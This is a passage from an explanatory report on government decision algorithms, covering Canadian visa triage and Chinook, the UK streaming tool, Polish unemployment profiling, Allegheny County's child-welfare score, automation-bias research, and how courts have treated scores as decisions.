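IRCC began using the system in 2018 for online visitor-visa applications from China and India, and extended it in January 2022 to all visitor-visa applications from outside Canada. IRCC (2022) said the system had already helped process more than a million applications and made assessing routine files 87% faster.

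The system for China applied two sets of rules, according to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which summarizes documents the government released. Staff in the Beijing office wrote the first set from statistics, industry trends and past cases. A program produced the second set by searching old applications for combinations of facts that reliably went with approval or refusal. These combinations form a decision tree, and IRCC sets a confidence threshold for how reliably a path through it must lead to the same outcome.

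Suppose officers approved 99% of past applicants who had visited Canada recently and had no adverse records, and 94% of similar applicants who had never visited. If the threshold is 98%, new applicants like the first group qualify for automatic approval of eligibility and those like the second do not. An application that doesn't qualify can therefore be only slightly less likely to succeed. IRCC treats some approvals from the past ten years as a sign of a routine case, according to its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022).

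After sorting, the system approves the eligibility of routine files and sends them to an officer, who checks admissibility and makes the final decision. The officer can overturn the eligibility finding. The other files go to officers according to their complexity. IRCC also sends a share of the automatically approved files to full human review to check that the rules still work.

According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, lawyers, policy experts, officers and data analysts review the rules before use, and the system cannot add new ones by itself. The learning happens before the rules go into use, which may explain why IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, says the department uses "predictive analytics for application triage" but "does not use intelligent automation." The distinction matters little to applicants, because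 rules learned from old decisions can reproduce the habits of the officers who made them.

The tools now reach well beyond visitor visas. The table groups the main uses in IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*.

| Application | What the software may do | Who or what produced the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overseas visitor visas, visitor records, and spouses or partners applying from Canada or abroad | Approve eligibility in routine cases | Officers and machine learning |
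| Work-permit extensions, post-graduation work permits and International Experience Canada permits | Approve eligibility in routine cases | Officers |
| Privately sponsored refugees | Approve the sponsor's part in routine cases | Officers |
| Electronic travel authorizations and emergency travel from Ukraine | Approve some applications completely | Officers |
| Study permits, seasonal farm workers and Global Skills Strategy work permits | Assign files to officers | Officers |

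### The one-way rule and the files left behind

IRCC gives accountability as one reason for the rule, since an officer makes every refusal and answers for it. The rule also limits the harm from errors. If the software wrongly finds a visitor eligible, an officer still sees the file and can reverse the finding. If the software could refuse applications, an applicant abroad might have to pay for a court case to correct a wrong refusal.

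The rule against automated refusals is mostly a matter of policy. IRCC cites section 186.1 of Canada's immigration statute as its authority to automate decisions, and the federal directive on automated decisions also permits full automation at the impact level of these tools. Neither would prevent a future minister from letting the software refuse applicants.

Critics object that the software can contribute to a refusal without recommending one. If it fast-tracks the easiest approvals, being left for manual review marks the remaining files as doubtful. Suppose officers would approve 800 of 1,000 applicants after a full review, and the software correctly fast-tracks 500 of those 800. The other 500 applicants include 300 who deserve approval and 200 who don't. An officer who knows only that a file needs manual review can infer a 40% chance that it deserves refusal, compared with 20% for all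 applicants. Removing a "complex" label would not hide this, because the officer would still know that the file was sent to manual review.

The inference is statistically sound, but it harms the 300 good applicants if officers rely on it instead of reading each application carefully. IRCC addresses this by training officers that the absence of an automatic approval is no reason to refuse. It also says that officers still approve most of the visitor-record applications that the tool leaves to them. This is somewhat reassuring, but officers could approve most applications and still wrongly refuse many.

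Immigration lawyers are less confident. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed said that officers become more likely to look for reasons to refuse once a file is flagged as high-risk. She pointed to internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each temporary-resident application. In thousands of refusal files, she has seen risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times. The flags may rarely affect decisions, or officers may not record it when they do.

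Approval rates alone can't settle this dispute, because officers should approve fewer complex files than routine ones if the sorting works at all. A better test would be to have officers review a mix of routine and complex files without seeing the scores. IRCC's quality check for in-Canada work permits tests whether officers reach the same positive findings as the tools. This can detect a rule that approves too many people, but not an officer who too readily refuses applicants the tools didn't approve.

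Slow processing can also harm applicants, even without a refusal. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares IRCC's impact assessment for visitor visas with applicants' accounts of the system. It draws on thousands of posts in online immigration forums, according to New Canadian Media, and found that applicants used one another's results to try to work out bank-balance requirements and the effects of nationality. Delays disrupted weddings, pregnancies and job offers, although IRCC rated the system's effects as moderate at most and reversible. Forum posts over-represent people with problems, so they can't show how common these harms are.

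Applicants have no formal way to challenge the triage classification itself, the lawyer Yameena Ansari told New Canadian Media. The outlet also reports that nobody outside the department has examined whether the triage produces uneven results between groups. There is reason to check, because a parliamentary committee concluded in 2022 that racial bias had contributed to low study-permit approval rates for French-speaking Africans, which had fallen as far as 27%. If a model is trained on decisions like those, applicants from the same group will have fewer ways to qualify for faster processing. The model also has no data on how refused applicants would have behaved in Canada, much as EPA's model had none on facilities nobody had inspected.

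### What officers see and what IRCC withholds

In some programs, IRCC lets officers see triage results. For in-Canada work permits, officers receive a spreadsheet with the triage result and key facts for each application, according to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023). The department tries to present the result neutrally and trains officers not to let it influence them. According to the user manual, the triage groups are administrative and give no guidance on an applicant's risk.

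That description is hard to accept in full because the sorting criteria include known concerns about admissibility. An officer who knows the criteria can infer something about risk from the group, regardless of what is written in the manual. Training is a weaker safeguard than leaving the triage result off the spreadsheet, since officers can't easily ignore what they have read.

IRCC's Integrity Trends Analysis Tool uses machine learning to find patterns of fraud in cases where officers confirmed that an applicant had tried to misuse a program, for example with forged documents. IRCC uses these patterns to pick incoming applications for further verification. It does not share the tool's output directly with the officers who decide those applications, and it says this separation protects against refusals based on a flag alone.

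Verification can replace a suspicion with a fact. Suppose the tool flags an application because its bank letter resembles earlier forgeries, and staff ask the bank whether it issued the letter. The deciding officer needs to see the bank's answer but not the flag. An air-permit office could handle a suspicious emissions report the same way. The separation is imperfect, because an officer who sees that colleagues checked a letter may guess why, even if the letter was genuine.

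### Canada's directive and its four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the federal rules for these tools. Before a department puts a system into production, it must publish an impact assessment, which uses a points formula to set the system's impact level. The department must adopt the safeguards for that level and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

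| Level | Expected effect | Who may decide | Peer review | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system alone | None required | A general account of common results |
| II | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | The system alone | At least one expert | An individual explanation with any refusal |
| III | High, hard to reverse and continuing | A person makes the final decision | At least one expert | An individual explanation with any refusal |
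| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision | At least two experts | An individual explanation with any refusal |

At every level, departments must tell people how they can challenge a decision and must document the decisions their systems make. The directive does not create a new appeal, so an applicant has only the options that immigration law already provides. The Secretariat planned to publish revised wording in late spring 2025, after its fourth review of the directive. Its guide to peer review, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025), still requires a review at Level II and above.

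The visitor-visa triage is at Level II, as were the other six systems, including the fraud-pattern tool, in IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a question in Parliament. The work-permit system, for example, reached that level with 52 risk points, and its 35 safeguard points did not earn a deduction. IRCC gave the highest-stakes answer on whether the decisions matter greatly to applicants, but it rated the tools' effects on rights, dignity, health and income as "little to no impact" because the tools cannot refuse anyone. The bar on refusals thus helps keep the score down, but critics dispute the underlying assumption that triage cannot hurt applicants it does not advance.

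Another answer understates the secrecy. The questionnaire adds points if the algorithm is a trade secret, and IRCC answered no. Elsewhere in the same assessment, IRCC says it may not disclose the rules or the officers' spreadsheets to the public, to protect the immigration system. Publishing every rule would help people tailor false applications, but a secret rule is as hard for an applicant to check when the government owns it as when a company does.

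Secrecy also makes it difficult to meet the Level II duty to explain refusals. The explanation must cover the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output and the main reasons for the decision. IRCC could meet this requirement without revealing the exact rules. For example, a refusal letter could state that the software sorted the file as non-routine and that an officer then doubted the applicant's income, and give the officer's reasons. Ansari says that applicants rarely learn how their files moved through the system and that the records they can request contain no simple note of whether automated triage was used. IRCC replies that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. In 2023 it told Parliament that nobody had found it in breach of the directive.

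Canada's National Research Council wrote the peer review of the visitor-visa system in 2018, before the directive took effect and four years before IRCC extended the system worldwide. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review does not cover everything the directive requires.

IRCC also says that tools that only assign files need no impact assessment because they neither make nor recommend decisions, so its study-permit triage has none. Its example of a possible low-complexity case is an applicant under 21 with complete documents and no adverse information. An older student might therefore be put in a different queue without any published assessment of the effect.

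### Chinook and the notes nobody kept

Chinook, the department's best-known tool, is a spreadsheet program built in Microsoft Excel. It copies applicants' details from the main case system and shows many applications on one screen, but it does not triage them. Officers can also use it to complete administrative steps for a batch of files at once. IRCC maintains that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence and makes no recommendations.

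Two of its features can still affect a refusal. According to an affidavit that Meurrens Law summarizes, officers can create "risk indicators" and local word flags to pick out applications of concern. A notes generator supplies standard wording for refusals. The program displays a message that using it doesn't replace reading the documents, and that officers should write their own note if the generated one doesn't match their reasons.

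IRCC did not keep the Chinook spreadsheets, so a court could read the officer's final notes but could not see which facts and flags had been on the screen or how long the officer had looked at them. In a 2021 pilot for spousal applications, IRCC also purged the triage reports after officers had used them. IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* (2020) had listed new rules on keeping and disposing of records among nine privacy risks in the China pilot. Deleting working files protects personal information, but those files may be the only evidence of how an officer reached a decision.

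In *Ocran* (2022), a Federal Court challenge to a refused study permit, the government filed an affidavit to answer the complaint that the official record was incomplete without the spreadsheets. Prehar, an immigration lawyer, recounts in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* that the judge dismissed the case on other grounds without deciding whether the record was incomplete. Prehar adds that the government was settling many other Chinook cases before a judge could hear them.

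In *Haghshenas* (2023), a refused work-permit applicant argued that artificial intelligence had decided his case through Chinook. The court found that an officer had made the decision. It held that judges must ask whether a decision is reasonable and the procedure fair, whether or not artificial intelligence was involved, because any other approach would "elevate process over substance." The judge also accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input to the decision. According to Prehar, nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook worked, and the government had not rebutted the applicant's description. The judge's finding about the input is therefore poor evidence of what the software does, but the legal holding does not depend on it.

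In *Raja* (2023), the applicant argued that Chinook produced notes too quickly for a proper assessment. The court rejected this because he had no evidence that the tool had made the officer overlook anything. Later judges have taken the same approach. In a family's case described in Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI*, the court also rejected an argument about Chinook as speculation.

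Applicants have done better by challenging the officer's reasons. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes were mostly standard sentences that appeared to come from Chinook. The court allowed standard wording in principle but set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical on the facts. In *Khosravi* (2023), the officer had ignored a detailed study plan. Justice Grammond, who decided both cases, did not know whether Chinook had caused the omission, but warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a "truncated vision of the application."

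*Mehrara* (2024) came closest to addressing the record-keeping problem. The court set aside a study-permit refusal because the officer had not answered the applicant's evidence about her career plans. It found no proof that Chinook had caused the error and held that it did not need the deleted material to decide the case. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reports that the court still cautioned that systematic deletion may not be best practice, particularly where risk indicators are present. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that *Mehrara* entitles applicants to know "not much at all" about such tools.

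Each of these rulings is defensible, since a court should not cancel a sound decision merely because an officer used a spreadsheet. Together, though, they leave applicants having to prove that Chinook affected the outcome when the government has deleted the material most likely to prove it. An applicant can still win if the officer's reasons plainly don't fit the evidence. But if an officer refuses someone because of a risk flag and then writes plausible reasons, the court cannot discover the flag. In Michigan, by contrast, the court could use a log of the software's actions to check the agency's account of who had decided a case.

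The gap will matter more as officers get access to newer tools. IRCC bars officers from using generative AI to decide applications. But according to New Canadian Media, the Toronto Star reported in March 2026 that the department had refused a permanent-residence applicant after an AI-assisted review that included made-up details of her job duties. To investigate such a case, a court would need the generated text, the source documents and the officer's edits. For Chinook, a saved copy of the applicant's row, with its flags and any generated wording, would answer most of the questions in these lawsuits. IRCC now lists an impact assessment as "in progress" for a processing aid that matches Chinook's description.

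### The UK's red, amber and green ratings

From at least 2015, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used a visa-streaming tool to rate visa applications red, amber or green before an official decided them. Officials saw the rating, which was a much more explicit sign of doubt than in Canada, where an officer might infer doubt from the pile a file came from. Nationality was one of the factors in the rating. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an account by the claimants' lawyers, says that applicants with "suspect" nationalities received higher risk scores, closer scrutiny and longer waits.

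The government's own inspector had raised concerns about the tool three years before the lawsuit ended its use. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, 2017) recommended changes to the quality checks on visa decisions, which took no account of "confirmation bias" when officials approved applications rated green. The inspector worried that an official might approve a weak application because the tool had rated it green, and that no manager would review it. The Home Office rejected this part of the recommendation because it did not accept that streaming determined officials' final decisions.

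Campaigners were more concerned about the red ratings. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, went to court with help from Foxglove, a legal non-profit, arguing that the tool was discriminatory under the Equality Act 2010 and irrational under common law, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). JCWI also alleged a feedback loop, in which biased enforcement and visa statistics kept the same countries on the suspect list, as Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* reported.

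An invented example shows how the two concerns could combine. Two countries each send 1,000 applicants, and in each group 100 deserve refusal. The tool rates the first country red and the second green. Officials read the first country's applications with suspicion and refuse all 100 weak ones, but also 150 good ones. They skim the second country's applications and refuse only 60 of the weak ones. The refusal rates are now 25% and 6%. If the Home Office uses those rates to update the tool, the first country stays red, even though both countries sent the same number of weak applications.

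Refusal rates have the same weakness as inspection findings do for EPA's model, because the agency's own decisions affect them. Reviewing a random sample without seeing the scores would have been a better check. Overstaying is another possible measure, but only for people who received a visa.

The Home Office withdrew the tool before a judge could rule. Government lawyers said in a letter of August 3, 2020, that the department would stop using it while redesigning the process, and the change took effect on August 7. The redesign would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality, according to Computer Weekly (2020). The department spoke publicly of making its processes "even more streamlined and secure," as quoted in Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020).

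So no court decided whether the tool broke the Equality Act, whether its use of nationality was irrational or whether the colors changed officials' decisions. The feedback loop is plausible, but it also remained an allegation. Proving it would have required the list of nationalities, the data used to update that list and the decisions for each rating. The inspector had already urged the department to be more open about the tool, warning in a later report quoted by EIN, an immigration-law news service, that a "cryptic" approach would fuel concerns about bias.

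The Home Office promised to finish the redesign by October 30, 2020. According to EIN, it introduced an "interim workflow routing solution" that year, and inspectors examined this replacement in a later report on visit visas. The visa operation processed more than 1.29 million visit applications in the first nine months of 2022.

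## How often officials depart from a score: Poland and Allegheny County

The Home Office denied that its color ratings determined officials' decisions, but no court tested the claim. In Poland, a computer sorted registered unemployed people into three groups from 2014 to 2019. Job-office staff could change the result and did so in 0.58% of cases, according to labor ministry figures. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff see a risk score when someone reports possible child abuse or neglect. They disagreed with the score about a third of the time, according to a 2022 Associated Press account of research at Carnegie Mellon University.

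The two rates measure different kinds of disagreement, so they are not a basis for ranking the two workforces. But they show that a right to override a score can work very differently in practice.

### Poland's three profiles

Polish job offices had too little money to help everyone who registered. A 2014 reform was supposed to allocate that money by a standard method instead of each counselor's judgment. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how the reform worked.

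The software used a points formula, without machine learning, based on 24 questions. It took the answers to eight from data the office already held, such as age, sex, education, disability and length of unemployment. A counselor asked the other 16 in an interview and picked the closest answers from fixed lists, which the ministry advised counselors to hide from the person. The software combined the points for each answer into two totals, one for the person's "distance from the labor market" and one for "job readiness," and used these to assign a profile.

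The shares in the table come from AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the system's abolition.

| Profile | "Employment potential" | Share of unemployed people | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Highest | 2–5% | A limited range, including money to start a business, plus Profile II services if the office saw a need |
| II | Average | About two-thirds | The widest range, if the office had the funds |
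| III | Lowest | About 30% | No regular programs, only optional or outsourced ones that few offices offered |

A Profile III result was therefore close to a refusal. The person stayed registered but could not get most kinds of help and had no way to appeal the profile. The ministry argued that people would give false answers if they knew the scoring rules, and it kept the rules secret until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016.

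### Why counselors rarely changed a profile

The 0.58% figure comes from a 2015 ministry document that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite. The same document shows that 49.3% of counselors had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how to do it. The average counselor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014. At a rate of 0.58%, a counselor who profiled all of them would have changed one or two results. The two researchers later reported a higher rate, though still below 4%.

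Counselors could accept a profile with no extra work, but to change one they had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. The ministry could inspect these changes. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail, but also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

Counselors had little time for doubt during the interviews, which lasted 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each required question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Counselors sometimes skipped a question because they thought they already knew the answer.

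The official rate also excludes cases in which counselors influenced the result without changing it afterwards. For example, the list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One counselor said she chose "too much competition" if a homeless person's main problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if it was hygiene. In the log, a profile based on such answers would appear as the computer's result, accepted without change, although the counselor's reading of the case had helped to produce it. Another strategy was to make sure that homeless people ended up in Profile III whatever the score. If the computer had assigned a different profile, the counselor had to override it, and the software recorded the change.

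Practice also varied between offices, which a national average does not show. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many staff treated the computer as the ultimate decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted it to suit the unemployed person.

The evidence suggests that accuracy does not explain why counselors left the profiles alone. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) reviewed the formula in *Are the algorithms misleading?* and found unreliable data, a misapplied psychometric model and a poorly defined main variable. They also found that the ministry had fitted the formula to its prior assumptions. It first aimed to put 60% of people in Profile II and 20% in each of the other two, then changed the targets to 70% and 15%. A person near a boundary could therefore change profile because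 the ministry wanted groups of a different size.

In the government's evaluation, 44% of job offices called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch, though GISWatch gives the 44% as a share of staff. Flaszyńska (2020), who examined why profiling failed, reports that staff felt hindered because each profile limited them to a fixed list of help. It seems unlikely that offices with such a low opinion of the tool independently agreed with more than 99% of its results, although a counselor can find a system useless without thinking that a particular result is wrong.

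### The ruling that ended profiling

Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the system, arguing that the law gave people no adequate way to contest a profile and that it let a minister, instead of parliament, decide what personal data the job offices would use. In a unanimous judgment, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), the Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) accepted only the second argument. It held that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile, and it gave the government 12 months to fix the law.

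The government's side argued that profiling was only a technical step before any final decision about help. The labor minister added that people could ask for a new profile at any time, and that an appeal body would have to assess an interview nobody had recorded. The lack of a recording was a real problem, but it is also a good reason to keep a better record. Without one, an unemployed person could not show that the counselor had ticked the wrong answer.

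The Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament, passed an act that abolished profiling from June 14, 2019. The ruling had not required abolition, since parliament could have written the list of data into the statute and kept the formula. The ruling also did not settle how much a counselor must do before a profile counts as a human decision.

### Allegheny County's screening score

In August 2016, Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for calls to its child-welfare hotline. A call screener writes down what the caller reports, looks up the family's records and runs the tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely the county is to remove a child from the home within two years. Removals depend partly on what the agency itself does, as do the inspection findings behind EPA's model.

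For most calls, the score is one consideration in deciding whether to investigate. For the highest scores, an investigation is the default, and only a supervisor can override it. An investigation is intrusive and can lead to a family losing custody of a child, although opening one imposes no legal penalty.

The tool draws on county records, such as earlier child-welfare reports and jail bookings, but not on what the caller has just said. A screener may therefore hear a frightening account from a teacher about a family with a low score, or a vague complaint from a feuding neighbor about a family with a high one. Polish counselors had only a few minutes of conversation, and most of what they learned went into the score, so they had no comparable second source.

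### When the score on the screen was wrong

Early in the tool's use, a software fault caused it to miscalculate some of the model's inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. This let researchers study whether screeners noticed bad scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated what each score should have been and compared decisions on calls with correct and incorrect scores.

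The researchers first established that the tool had changed screeners' behavior, because departures from wrong scores would have meant nothing if screeners had ignored the tool. They then found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

In an invented example, 200 calls appear on the screen with a score of 18. The score is correct for 100 of them, but the other 100 should have shown 8. Screeners who relied only on the displayed score would investigate both groups equally often. If the screeners actually investigate 75 of the first group and 55 of the second, other information must have influenced their decisions. But if they investigate only 35 of every 100 calls that correctly show an 8, the wrong score still caused about 20 extra investigations, so the staff only partly corrected for the error.

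This is better evidence than an override count because the researchers had a separate estimate of the right score. It is weaker than a randomized trial because the fault may have affected some kinds of families more than others. The recalculated score is also only a prediction. The errors studied conflicted with other facts the screener could see. An error caused by wrong county records would be harder to catch, since the screener reads the same records.

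### Later evaluations in Allegheny

In a 2019 evaluation commissioned by the county, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince at Stanford found that the tool had modestly improved the identification of children who needed further help without increasing the number of investigations. They found no evidence that it had made decisions more consistent from one screener to another, which is one of the usual arguments for using a score.

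Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of Allegheny County's decisions in their 2022 paper *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. The gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children was 9% with screeners making the decisions, and would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone. In interviews, the workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limits.

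A smaller gap does not by itself prove that the decisions were more accurate. Testing accuracy requires knowing what would have happened to each child under the opposite decision, which researchers can't observe. County officials correctly called the algorithm-only comparison hypothetical, because the tool had never made decisions alone, but the comparison still shows that human judgment made a large difference.

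In January 2023, when the tool was still in use, the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining it over concerns about discrimination against families with disabilities. Screeners' overrides would only partly address these concerns, because each override applies to one call and doesn't remove the inputs that raise a disabled parent's score.

### What a low override rate can mean

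Suppose an office handles 1,000 files a year, and its staff override the score in 10 of them. The override rate is 1% whether the score is wrong in exactly those 10 cases, which means the staff have done a perfect job, or in 200 cases, which means they have missed at least 190 errors.

A high departure rate is equally ambiguous. Suppose the score points to the wrong outcome in 100 of the 1,000 files, so following it every time gives 900 correct decisions. Careful staff depart from the score in 60 files, 45 where it was wrong and 15 where it was right, and make 930 correct decisions. Overconfident staff depart from it in 150 files, 60 where it was wrong and 90 where it was right. They catch more of the score's errors than the careful staff but make only 870 correct decisions, fewer than if they had always followed the score.

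An office therefore also needs to know what share of wrong scores staff correct and what share of right scores they override. Measuring either requires a judgment of the right answer that is independent of both the score and the official who saw it. The table lists several ways to approximate such a judgment.

| What the office can check | If staff review properly and the score is usually right | If nobody is really checking |
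|---|---|---|
| A second reviewer's decisions on a random sample of accepted files | Mostly the same as the first official's | Often different |
| Files where the office later finds a data error | Staff had often departed from the score | Staff had followed it as usual |
| Time spent and documents opened | Longer on difficult files | Short and much the same on every file |
| Overrides by each official and office | Differences that the cases explain | A few people make nearly all of them |

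None of these is conclusive alone. A quick decision may be right because the file is simple, and a second reviewer can share the first one's mistakes. Score-blind review measures the score's influence more directly, but it cannot show whether that influence was good. In Poland, the short interviews and the flaws in the formula suggest a lack of checking. However, the published figures don't include a second review of the 99.42% of profiles that officials accepted, so nobody can say how many of those were wrong.

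### Experiments on automation bias

Laboratory and survey experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide in advance when the advice conflicts with other evidence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands for a 2023 article, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants made decisions about schoolteachers' contracts after receiving a prediction that other information in the file contradicted. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

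In the first study, with 605 participants, and the second, with 904, people did not follow the algorithm's advice more than the expert's. The researchers concluded that they had found no automation bias. The result shows that people gave a computer's advice no more authority than a person's, but they could still have relied too heavily on both.

The second study also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a negative prediction about a teacher from an ethnic minority, whether an algorithm or an expert had made it. A third study, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern. That study took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused many parents, often from minorities, of childcare-benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made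 officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, that alertness might fade as officials forget the scandal.

Selective adherence is a serious problem for an office that relies on overrides as a safeguard. If officials correct harsh scores for applicants they find sympathetic and accept them for others, the override rate will look reassuring even though the office treats applicants less equally than before. An office should track which applicants benefit from overrides as well as how many overrides there are.

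*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, published in 2025, reports a larger experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair, and both groups were equally likely to follow them. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override recommendations. They had relevant experience from working in human resources and banking, but no reason to suspect the recommendation in any single case, because discrimination usually shows up only across many cases.

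Evidence from real decisions is more mixed. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether a judge received a risk assessment before deciding on bail. The assessment did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, but following the algorithm alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made with or without the assessment. The trial therefore supports leaving bail decisions to a judge, but it gives the county little reason to pay for the score.

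Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits Allegheny, where screeners had information that the tool did not.

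### Green's critique and the replies to it

Ben Green drew on such findings in his 2022 article *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and made two objections to them. First, people generally can't do what the policies ask, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and have trouble judging how accurate an algorithm is. Second, promising oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt tools they should not use at all. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official who failed to catch it, even though the agency chose the tool.

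Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the choice, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and then let the public review the plan. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* makes a related argument about European law, that an agency must keep assessing whether human control is effective, because untested oversight may even leave people worse off.

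The best replies come from field studies. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded from the incorrect scores in Allegheny that full automation is risky and that staff must be free to depart from a tool's score. Cheng and colleagues found that the same staff narrowed a racial gap. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills report a randomized trial in which some child-protection workers in Colorado saw a risk score and others did not. Children whose cases went to workers with the score had fewer hospital visits for injuries, though those workers had not simply investigated more of the highest-scoring families. The score seems to have helped them use their judgment better.

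These studies disprove the strongest version of Green's first objection, that people can never oversee an algorithm well. They are weaker evidence against his proposal, which would let an agency rely on oversight it had shown to work. Allegheny County could offer some evidence that its oversight works, but Poland could not have, because its own figures suggested that counselors almost never used their power to depart from a score.

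Green's second objection still holds in both Poland and Allegheny County. Even good screeners can correct only the calls they see, and they cannot remove a badly chosen input from the model, so an agency does not answer a complaint about the tool's design by pointing to its staff's right to override the score.

### Conditions for a real power to disagree

The first condition is that officials have information independent of the score. Allegheny's screeners could compare the score with the caller's account. In Michigan, investigators worked from the same rules and wage figures as the software, and the agency reversed 44% of their fraud findings. A permit writer who has only a facility's score and the compliance history behind it is in much the same position as those investigators. Reading the engineering review or talking to the inspector would give the permit writer grounds to disagree with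 the score.

Officials also need time to use that information. The evidence for this is mostly circumstantial, because the Polish figures don't compare rushed counselors with unhurried ones. But a person who has 15 or 20 seconds per question can hardly investigate whether a standard answer fits. An office that adopts a score to save staff time should check that staff still have enough time to question the score.

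Officials' practical ability to depart from a score matters more than their formal authority to do so. Polish counselors could change a profile themselves by typing a reason, while screeners in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the default at the highest scores. Allegheny staff still departed from wrong scores, despite the higher formal barrier. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 article based on the Polish system, helps explain this. It identifies policy, organization, professionalism and technology as four kinds of factors that affect whether frontline staff can oversee a system, and argues that research has focused too much on individuals' cognitive limits.

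The last condition is that disagreement carries no penalty, and Allegheny did not fully meet it either. In a 2022 study, Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed screeners and found that pressure from the organization affected how much the screeners relied on the tool. An office must still log overrides for the audit trail, but it can remove the imbalance that Poland built into its software, where only disagreement required an explanation. It can require officials to write a reason when they follow a high score too, and have supervisors review a sample of both kinds of decision, so that agreeing with the computer is no longer a safe way to avoid attention.

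## When courts treat a score as the decision: SCHUFA and Loomis

In the European Union, officials' habit of following a score can have legal consequences. In December 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit score was itself an automated decision because lenders relied on it so heavily. Wisconsin's supreme court had taken a different approach in 2016, when it let judges consider a risk score at sentencing if the score was not the deciding factor and came with written warnings.

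Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies only if three conditions are all met, as the Court of Justice of the European Union explains in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). There must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing, including profiling," and it must have legal effects on the person concerned or affect them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their reliability.

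The court reads Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organization can break it even if nobody complains. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it and protects the person's rights, or if the person has explicitly consented. A permit office would normally need an authorizing law, since a permit is not a contract and an applicant who needs a permit can hardly refuse consent.

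### Why a credit score counted as a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, scores consumers' creditworthiness for banks and other businesses. After a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ, she asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and delete entries she thought were wrong. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) reports that SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96%. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

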